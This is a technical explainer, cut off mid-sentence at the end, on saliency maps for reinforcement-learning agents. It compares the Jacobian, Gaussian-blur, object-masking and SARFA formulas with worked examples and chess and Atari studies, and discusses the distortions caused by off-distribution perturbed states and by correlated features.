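# Saliency Maps for Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Invalid Perturbed States and Correlated Features

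## Agents, states and what a saliency map shows

A saliency map is an overlay on a machine-learning model's input that marks the parts that mattered most for one output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which label photographs as, for example, "bird" or "bus", and later for reinforcement-learning agents. An agent's output is an action, such as moving a paddle, playing a bishop or braking.

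In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment that returns rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The example Atari network in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why the agent made a move by reading them, which is why people want saliency maps.

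### Pong in the language of reinforcement learning

Pong is a video game version of table tennis and a popular toy problem in reinforcement learning. The agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left one, and each tries to get the ball past the other.

The standard definitions are in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a representation of its situation, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the next state. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, which describes the version of the game that most researchers use, lists six actions: do nothing, fire, left, right, and fire combined with either direction. The reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 at every other step.

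The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used γ = 0.99 for its Pong agent. With this setting, a point 70 steps from now counts about half as much as a point on the next step.

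An agent's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *value* V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values for the actions in state s, weighted by their probabilities under the policy.

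The difference between V and Q matters a lot for saliency. Suppose the ball is about to reach the right edge and the agent's paddle is slightly too low. Moving up saves the point and moving down loses it, so their Q-values are far apart. Now suppose the agent has just hit a shot that the opponent cannot reach. V(s) is high, and all six Q-values are nearly the same, because the paddle's next move cannot change who wins the point.

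Atari agents come in two common designs. A deep Q-network, the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), has one output per action, and each output is an estimate of that action's Q-value. Once trained, the agent normally takes the action with the largest. An actor-critic network, which is what Greydanus and colleagues trained, has one output per action plus one more. The extra output estimates V(s). The others are *logits*, raw scores that can be any number, and a function called *softmax* turns them into the probabilities of the policy:

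$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here z_a is the logit of action a. Three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### What counts as a feature

A state should contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A single Pong frame doesn't, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* dealt with this by stacking the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so one state is a block of 28,224 numbers. Greydanus and colleagues instead fed in one 80 by 80 pixel frame at a time and gave the network a memory. Papers on saliency tend to call the network's current input the "state" in both cases.

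States don't have to be pictures. The Farama Foundation also offers Pong as the 128 bytes of the console's memory. A chess agent's state is a board. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The agent's state is a list of temperatures and other sensor readings.

A *feature* is one part of the state that gets its own score. In *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), the features of a chess position are the 64 squares, and the features of an Atari screen are its pixels. A square means something by itself because it either holds a piece, such as a white knight, or is empty, but a single grey pixel means almost nothing until its neighbours make it part of a ball or a wall. Features can also be sensor readings, which vary by degrees. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026)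 scores readings such as the aircraft's position, the coordinates of a no-fly zone and the location of the target.

These differences determine what "removing a feature" can mean. A knight can be taken off a chessboard, but a vat always has some temperature, so that temperature can only be replaced with another.

### A claim about one state and one action

A saliency map is a claim about which inputs mattered for a particular action in a particular state. If the state or the action changes, the map may change completely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts explanations by whether they target a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action, and puts saliency maps in the last group. Explanations of a single action are usually called *local*. A *global* explanation describes how the agent behaves in general.

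People very easily go from a claim about one state to a general claim about the agent. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached the agent, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, it highlighted the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfit to this one opponent.

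That may be right, but the map shows only that blurring the screen near the paddle changed the network's output in that frame, while blurring it near the ball hardly changed it. The map contains no data on how the agent would play against a different opponent. It is also consistent with an agent that tracks the ball closely. The blur affected only the latest frame, and the network's memory still carried information from earlier ones, so such an agent could respond very little when the ball goes missing for a single frame.

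It is also hard to infer an agent's goals from a saliency map. High saliency for a target's location shows that the agent's output depends on that location, which would be just as true of an agent that had learned to keep away from the target. The air-traffic paper nonetheless interprets high saliency for the target's location, late in a flight, as a sign of the agent's "precision and intent" in lining up with it.

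Some causes of an action lie outside the current state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes an agent in a grid world that must pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. If the agent moves right, a sensible explanation is that it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is to the right. A saliency map explains the move only as a function of the current input, so it leaves out plans, goals and outside events.

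Saliency maps are also hard to verify. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody independently knows the true reason for a complex network's output, so a map can look plausible and be wrong without anyone being able to tell. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as software that supports gradient methods, which gives researchers a complicated machine whose workings they already know and can check a map against.

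### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods measure how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For an output f and a pixel x_i, the simplest score is the derivative ∂f/∂x_i, and one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels. This takes little compute and the score has an exact mathematical meaning, but the network must be differentiable and its internals accessible. Greydanus and colleagues complained that the resulting maps are often hard to interpret, and that a step in the direction of the gradient tends to lead away from anything that looks like a real screen. Gradient methods are still used, for example in *STAR* (2026), a paper on robot control that uses them to check whether a robot's predicted movement depends on the pixels of the object that matters for its task.

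Perturbation methods alter one feature of a state s by a visible amount to get a new state s′, run the agent on s′, and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the screen; when the patch covers the Pong ball, the blur makes the ball's exact position uncertain. Puri and colleagues remove a piece from the chessboard. These methods need only the agent's outputs, so they work on programs with no usable gradient, such as the chess engine Stockfish. However, they require at least one extra run of the agent for every feature scored, and someone has to choose how to alter each feature.

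Of the 32 works on saliency maps that Saulières lists, ten use perturbations and seven use gradients. The other fifteen use attention mechanisms, which are modules inside the network that weight regions of the image while the network runs.

### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Both families came from work on image classifiers. A single decision by an agent resembles classification, since a network maps an input to an output, but two differences complicate applying these methods to agents.

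An agent's actions affect which inputs it sees later, whereas an image classifier's labels do not. A Pong agent's next screen depends on where it moved its paddle, and over a whole game its moves affect the range of screens it sees. An agent that always returns the ball from the upper half of the court will have little experience of rallies in the lower half. Whether an altered screen is familiar to the network therefore depends partly on how the agent plays, not only on the rules of Pong.

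The outputs also differ. A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is. The equation Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) separates the two, where V(s) is the value of the state and A(s,a), the *advantage*, is how much better action a is than the policy's average. Suppose up has a Q-value of 0.5 and down has 0.3, and blurring a patch of the screen lowers both by 0.4. A method that measures only the change in the chosen action's Q-value will mark the patch as important, even though up still beats down by 0.2 and the patch did not affect the choice between them.

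Saliency maps of actual agents differ depending on whether they explain the agent's value estimate or its choice of action. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes separate gradient maps for the value and the policy, and attributes the wide spread of the value map to the value being an assessment of the whole state. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an earlier driving agent whose network estimated state value and advantage in separate streams. The advantage stream's map highlighted nearby cars in critical situations and nothing on a clear road, where the choice of action hardly mattered. Greydanus and colleagues draw two maps for every frame, blue for the policy and red for the value.

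### Two problems with altering features one at a time

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA, a perturbation method that scores a feature by its effect specifically on the chosen action. Two of the limitations they list for it apply to nearly every method that alters a state one feature at a time.

One problem is that the altered state may be invalid. Removing features one by one will produce chess positions without a king, which are illegal, and Pong screens without a paddle, which never occur in play. The network still returns an output for such a state, and the method turns that output into a score. In chess, Puri and colleagues skipped any removal that left an illegal position. For Atari, they blurred patches of the screen, and no rules define which blurred screens are legal.

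The method also scores each feature separately, ignoring how features depend on one another. They acknowledged that this may make the map incorrect. Suppose two white pieces guard the same square, and white's best move works only because that square is guarded. If either piece is removed, the other still guards the square, so the move stays good and both pieces can score close to zero.

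## How the saliency of a feature for one action is calculated

How much either problem distorts a saliency map depends on the formula used to calculate it. The Jacobian map, Gaussian-blur saliency, object masking and SARFA, which all appeared between 2015 and 2019, cover the main options. They differ in how they change a feature and in which of the agent's outputs they compare, and these differences alone can give the same feature completely different saliencies.

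### The Jacobian map

A network's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The driving agent with separate value and advantage streams, mentioned earlier, comes from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015). It plays Enduro, an Atari racing game. For each pixel x_i, Wang and colleagues calculated two scores:

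$$S_V[i] = \left|\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial x_i}\right| \qquad S_A[i] = \left|\frac{\partial A(s,\hat a)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here â is the action with the largest advantage, which the agent normally takes. Each pixel of the grey frame was then tinted red in proportion to its score. The value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains such derivatives using a linear approximation of the Q-value. Near the current state, Q(s,a) ≈ w·s + b, where w contains the derivative for each pixel. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, brightening it by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.005.

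The approximation only works for small changes. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 3 the derivative is zero, so the Jacobian map marks the feature as irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The absolute value also discards the sign, so the map cannot show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the output for the action.

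Differentiating the advantage instead of the Q-value is a way to make the map about the action. It isn't quite clean in this network, which calculates its Q-values as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Without the subtraction, training could add any constant to V and take it away from every A, and the Q-values would stay the same. With it, a pixel that raises all the advantages equally has no effect on the Q-values. Such a pixel would still get a high score in a map of the stream's raw output.

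### Blurring a patch of the screen

To score the location (i, j), Greydanus and colleagues mix the current frame I with a blurred copy A(I) of the same frame:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M_ij gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, which peaks at (i, j) and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blurred copy is made with a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The new frame is therefore blurry around (i, j) and unchanged far from it.

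Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur to introduce as little new information as possible. A grey square would hide the ball just as well, but it would also add edges and a new colour that the network may respond to. They give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant.

The network then runs on the new frame, with its memory of earlier frames unchanged. Writing z for the logits and a prime for the outputs on the blurred frame, the two scores are

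$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\,(V - V')^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did. To save time, they scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces an 80 by 80 frame from 6,400 locations to 256. They then enlarged the grid of scores to fit the screen.

S_π sums over all the actions without singling out the one the agent took, so the maps for "up" and "down" are identical. It is also computed from logits, although only the differences between logits affect the policy. If an agent has three actions and a blur lowers each logit by 1, S_π is 1.5 even though every action keeps the same probability.

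The formula can also be applied to things other than pixels, such as the network's memory. Greydanus and colleagues shrank this memory by 1% and found that their Pong and Breakout agents responded most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be most sensitive to any change at that moment.

### Masking an object

Iyer and colleagues score whole objects. Their program finds them by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man across the screen and marks the places where the two agree. It then paints over one object in the background colour, which gives a new state s_o, and calculates

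$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if the Q-value falls when it disappears, which makes w positive, and "bad" if the Q-value rises, which makes w negative. They say this takes 2k runs of the network for k objects, though k + 1 should be enough, because the original Q-value is the same every time.

This formula includes the action but not its alternatives. A ghost that threatens Pac-Man whichever way Pac-Man turns will therefore look very important on the map for every move.

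Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip of the agent playing and judged whether three frames of an object map came from that clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other task, they predicted the agent's next move. The half who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and the half who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

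The comparison put the maps at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots and did not show the walls or identify the objects. They still helped in some situations. At one junction, 60% of the map group correctly predicted that Pac-Man would continue down towards the pellets, while 75% of the screenshot group expected it to turn left for a cherry.

### SARFA: specificity and relevance

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, after finding that the earlier formulas marked the wrong chess pieces. In their main example, white moves a bishop to the square b6, where it traps black's rook and queen. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web introduction to the method, go through the effects of removing three other pieces:

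- A white knight protects b6. Without it, the bishop move no longer works, so the knight should score high.
- The white queen takes no part in the trap. Removing it makes white's position much worse, but the bishop move is still about as good relative to white's other moves. The queen should score low.
- Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. The original move is no worse than before, so the pawn should score low too.

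Object masking marks the queen as important because masking it lowers the Q-value of the bishop move. The blur method's formulas mark both the queen and the pawn, since perturbing the queen changes the value estimate and perturbing the pawn changes the policy.

SARFA deals with the queen by comparing Q-values only relative to each other. It puts them through a softmax:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

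Here â is the action to explain and s′ is the state after the change. P only puts the Q-values on a common scale and is not the agent's policy, since the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. If a change moves every Q-value by the same amount, P stays the same and Δp is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property *specificity*.

To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a second softmax to the rest, which gives the distribution P_rem. It measures how far this distribution moves with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

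$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{rem}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{rem}(s',a)}{P_{rem}(s,a)} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

K is 1 if the other actions keep their standing relative to each other, and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. This is the *relevance* term. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two positive numbers. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Using it is meant to give a high score only to features with both a high Δp and a high K.

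The sums include only actions that are legal in both states. This matters in chess because removing a piece also removes its moves. The formula therefore cannot score the piece that makes the move being explained, since that move has no Q-value once the piece is gone. Puri and colleagues' map of a queen sacrifice nevertheless highlights the queen, so their program presumably has a separate rule for the moving piece.

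### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first. That action's softmax probability is e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.665. The table shows each formula's result for four possible effects of changing a feature. The blur score uses the same numbers as logits.

| Values after the change | Object masking | Blur score S_π | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
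| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.243 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3, 1, 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.179 | 1 | −0.43 |

The first row shows the white queen's case. All the Q-values fall by 1, so the order of the actions stays the same. Object masking gives a score of 1, and SARFA gives 0, the score Puri and colleagues wanted.

In the second row, only the chosen action gets worse, and it now ties with the second action. Object masking gives 1 again, so its score does not distinguish this row from the first. The blur score is lower than in the first row, even though only this change affects the decision. SARFA gives about 0.39.

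The third row resembles the pawn. The chosen action keeps its Q-value of 2, but the third action rises from 0 to 2 and ties with it. The chosen action's probability drops by 0.243, as in the second row. The relative probabilities of the other two actions swap from 73% and 27% to 27% and 73%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.46 and a K of 0.68. SARFA's score is about 0.36, only 8% lower than in the second row, where the chosen action itself got worse.

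### A mild penalty for irrelevance

That is a very small reduction for the type of feature that the relevance term is meant to remove. Puri and colleagues write that the score should be low if the KL divergence is high, whatever Δp is, but in this example the score cannot become low. The KL divergence is at most 1.31, which happens if all the remaining probability moves to the third action. With the same Δp, the score would then be 0.31, about a fifth less than with no penalty.

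Because the score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, it is close to 2Δp when Δp is much smaller than K, and K has little effect. With a Δp of 0.02, halving K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score by only 2%.

The penalty is stronger when the Q-values are further apart, because the KL divergence can then be much larger. The score therefore depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the SARFA score but not the agent's best actions. The score in the second row of the table is 0.39, but it would be 0.04 if all the Q-values were ten times smaller and 0.67 if they were ten times larger.

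Real agents can have Q-values that are very close together. For an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, while the average state value was about 15. If the Q-values of Seaquest's other 17 actions were all only 0.04 lower than the best action's, the best action would have a softmax probability of just under 6%, and no feature could get a SARFA score above about 0.11. Rescaling each map to the full colour range makes it readable, but a bright spot on one map may then represent a much smaller effect than a bright spot on another.

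There is some evidence that the relevance term helps in chess. Puri and colleagues compared the full formula, which is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, with Δp alone, K alone, and the average, geometric mean and minimum of the two. The harmonic mean best matched human experts' judgments about which pieces mattered. The penalty probably has more effect in chess than in my three-action example or in Seaquest, because the Q-values of chess moves can be far apart, as with a blunder and a good move.

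The definition of K is also easy to get backwards. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) defines K as the KL divergence itself, which would give the second row of the table a score of 0.

### When the change makes the action look better

Puri and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1, which assumes that Δp is positive. But Δp can easily be negative, for example when removing an enemy piece that guards a square makes a move to that square more attractive.

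The harmonic mean is only meaningful for positive numbers, so the formula behaves oddly when Δp is negative. In the last row of the table, the chosen action's Q-value rises to 3, Δp is −0.179 and the score is −0.43. This score is larger in magnitude than the 0.39 in the second row, although the probability changed less. As Δp approaches −K, the denominator approaches zero and the score's magnitude grows without limit.

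If Δp is below −K, the score becomes positive again. Suppose a change turns the Q-values from 5, 4 and 0 into 10, 0 and 4. The chosen action is now far better than the others. Here Δp = −0.27 and K = 0.21, so the formula gives a score of about 1.74, although a feature that actually supports the action can score at most 1.

A program can avoid this by setting the score to 0 whenever Δp is negative. The map then leaves out every feature that counts against the chosen action. Object masking keeps these features and gives them a negative sign.

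### The chess evidence for SARFA

In their main test of usefulness, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, each with one correct move. The players had ratings between 1600 and 2000, the level of a strong club player. A puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
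| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps raised players' accuracy by almost 16 percentage points and saved them about ten seconds per puzzle. The maps from the blur method's formula made players slightly faster but less accurate than no map. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the maps highlighting several pieces that were irrelevant to the tactic.

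The paper's text and table contradict each other on object masking, so one of them must be wrong. The text describes object-masking maps as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps" because they highlight few pieces. In the table, players who saw these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took 25 seconds longer.

The paper's headline figures don't match the table either. It claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces time by 31% over existing approaches. In the table, SARFA's accuracy is 32 points higher than the blur formula's and 48 points higher than object masking's, and its times are 6% and 34% shorter. The table also has no error bars. I would therefore not rely on the exact size of SARFA's lead, especially over object masking.

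Better puzzle scores also don't show that a map is faithful to the engine, Stockfish. Stockfish had usually found the correct move, so a map of the pieces that matter for that move works as a hint. A map drawn by a good chess teacher would help at least as much while containing no information about Stockfish.

For the second test, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles and asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that were important for the correct move. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. SARFA achieved an AUC of 0.92, better than both older formulas. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, Huber and colleagues point out that this test measures agreement with human reasoning, not with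 the agent's.

Puri and colleagues also used the dataset to check whether the maps are robust to irrelevant changes. They removed from each position one random piece that the experts had considered unimportant and recalculated the maps. The AUC was still 0.92, as it was when they instead removed a piece that SARFA had marked as unimportant.

This result is reassuring, but the test is not very strict, because an AUC over 100 puzzles can stay the same while individual maps change. The version that uses the pieces SARFA rates as unimportant is also partly circular, since a piece normally gets a low score because removing it has little effect on how the chosen move compares with the others.

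The evidence from other games consists of examples from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, in which SARFA's maps are more focused than the blur method's. Puri and colleagues used Greydanus and colleagues' agents for these games. Those agents are actor-critic networks and have no Q-values, so Puri and colleagues presumably used the logits instead. In that case, P is the agent's actual policy, and Δp is the real drop in the action's probability.

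### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Saulières's 2025 survey still presents the blur method and SARFA among the main perturbation methods for agents. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gradients to train an agent rather than to explain it. It calculates the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the image, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the rest. It then uses the masked images to teach the network which regions matter for how the environment changes.

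*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* tracks its saliency scores over a whole flight. The score for the no-fly zone's coordinates rises to a peak, then drops below the score for the target as the aircraft leaves the zone.

The most systematic recent study is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025). It converts saliency maps into numbers and tracks them throughout training, whereas most papers show maps for a few frames from one trained agent and interpret them by eye. In this paper, "attention" means saliency, not the attention modules that some networks contain.

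Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is neither a perturbation nor a plain gradient. It starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and q_ij measures how much neuron i in the layer below contributed to it. The total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next.

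Beylier and colleagues then added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged it over 50 states. They used the same states throughout training, so any change in an object's share of the relevance had to come from the network. The method traces relevance back from the last hidden layer, which in an actor-critic network feeds both the policy and the value estimate. The shares therefore describe what the agent's decisions and evaluations depend on in general, and don't explain any single action.

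In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. Agents trained with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN) or its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. These results are much better evidence than a map alone, because the maps predicted which agents would fail and which change would cause it.

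The difference may come partly from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also performed better with the new colours, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

A custom version of Pong gave similar results for rewards. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that was worthless in one version and earned the agent a point per hit in another. Agents attended mostly to the original ball when the second was worthless, and mostly to the second ball when it earned points. When they could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one they attended to more. Agents that got nothing for the second ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes chased it.

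The third case was a simulated human arm that had to press the correct one of four buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied largely on their sense of the arm's position. Agents trained with moving buttons attended to the buttons significantly more (p = 0.009, with ten agents per group), but they also scored much lower on the task, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. Gradient maps showed a difference in attention in the same direction, but it was not conclusive.

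Beylier and colleagues repeated their Atari and Pong analyses with plain gradients, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and with a version of Greydanus and colleagues' blur. The main patterns remained, with DQN and QR-DQN still favouring the bricks and the Pong agents the same balls, but the shares of saliency varied a lot between methods. In the custom Pong games, the three alternatives put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, far more than LRP did. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO than the other methods did.

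An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the Pong ball, its share was already much higher before the agent had learned anything. Size can therefore distort a comparison between the ball and the paddle on one agent's map, but not a comparison of the ball's share between two agents on the same screens.

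## Perturbed states that could never occur

Blur saliency, object masking and SARFA all compare the agent's output for a real state with its output for a perturbed one. The perturbed state is *off-distribution* if the agent encounters it neither in training nor when it acts. The term covers forbidden states, impossible images, legal states that the agent never reaches, and internally inconsistent sequences, so a check that detects one kind can easily miss the others.

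### Four kinds of off-distribution state

Forbidden states break the rules of the environment, such as a chessboard without a king or a Pong screen without a paddle. In chess, software can detect many of them. The python-chess library has error flags for problems such as a missing king, too many kings, and pawns on the first or last rank. But it still lets people work with these positions, under rules described in its documentation as a kind of "pseudo-chess", so anyone who writes a saliency program has to run the validity check themselves.

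Impossible images are screens that no game state could produce. Pong always draws its ball as a solid rectangle, so a screen that shows the ball as a faint smudge is impossible. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe an Atari game as a hidden game state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles, plus a function that draws the screen from it. Blurs and grey squares change the picture but not the game state, so the result is usually a screen the function could not have drawn. Object masking sometimes avoids this. For example, painting over a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man produces the same screen as eating it.

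Legal states can be unfamiliar too. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by how an agent could reach them. An agent reaches *on-policy* states by following its own policy. Only a different policy would reach *off-policy* states. *Unreachable* states make sense in the game, but no policy reaches them from the usual start. In Amidar, for example, the player scores by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. Starting the game with one segment already filled in creates an unreachable state, although the game should be no harder to play.

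Perturbing one frame can make it contradict the others when the agent sees or remembers more than one. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the latest frame, so a moving ball can vanish for one frame and then return. If a deep Q-network receives four frames and a perturbation moves the ball only in the last one, the ball's new position doesn't match the velocity implied by the earlier frames, even though each frame may look normal on its own.

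Perturbing a chess network's input can also produce impossible states. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) studies networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. These networks receive the current position and the seven before it. Deleting a knight from only the current board makes it disappear between two moves without being captured. Deleting it from all eight boards can also create an impossible history, in which a player ignores a check.

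A small contradiction in a model's input can have a large effect on its output. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* examines ChessGPT, a language model that predicts chess moves from written game records. The records mark a check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the moves already imply it. Without the plus sign, the model had almost a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move. ChessGPT is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but an agent that receives redundant inputs could react in the same way.

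### Removing pieces from a chessboard

Chess has exact rules, so it should be the easiest place to avoid forbidden states. Puri and colleagues' rule of skipping illegal removals covers the kings, but removing other pieces can also create an impossible position. Suppose it is white's turn, with a white rook on e1, a black knight on e5, the black king on e8 and nothing else on that file. If a program removes the knight, the rook checks the black king while white is to move. This cannot happen in a real game, because black would have had to deal with the check on the previous turn. python-chess flags such positions as "opposite check".

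If the method skips the removal, the knight gets no score, even though it may be the most important piece on the board. The knight cannot leave the file without exposing its king, so white's best move might be to attack the knight with a pawn. The knight's square on the saliency map would be blank because its importance was never measured, but a reader would probably conclude that the knight didn't matter.

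Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, tries to repair such positions. The method explains Stockfish's evaluation of a position by removing different combinations of pieces, creating up to 10,000 altered boards per position. It uses these to estimate each piece's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Both kings always stay on the board. If an altered board is illegal, the program gives the turn to the other side. If the board is still illegal, the program records an evaluation of 0.5, a draw.

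These repairs affect the scores. In the example with the rook, white loses a turn. The default of 0.5 can be further off. Spinnato converts Stockfish's evaluation s, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into white's probability of winning:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

A lead of 900, about the value of a queen, gives a probability of 0.965. If a board with this lead cannot be repaired, the program counts it as even.

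Legal boards can also mislead. In one of Spinnato's positions, black is winning and a white pawn on f4 gets a score in black's favour, because white could give checkmate on several of the altered boards if the pawn were gone. Spinnato presents this as a useful pattern for players to notice, even where they can't exploit it in the current game. He also warns that many of the altered boards may be unreachable from the real position, and that a piece's score is not the change that removing it from the real position would cause.

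*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, which allows it to score the king. The approach matched existing methods on 102 chess puzzles. However, moving the king tests whether its location matters, which is a narrower question than whether the piece matters.

### What removal does to SARFA's softmax

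SARFA uses only moves that are legal in both positions, which affects the scores even when the new position is legal. Removing a piece can open lines that give other pieces new moves, or expose a king to a check that its player must answer.

Suppose three moves have the earlier Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the move to explain is the first, which has a softmax probability of 0.665. A perturbation then removes the piece that could have made the second move, and the other two Q-values stay the same. If each position used its own list of moves, the first move's probability would rise to 0.881 only because the second move was no longer on the list. With the shared list, which omits the second move, the probability is 0.881 in both positions, so Δp is 0, as it should be.

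This rule has some side effects:

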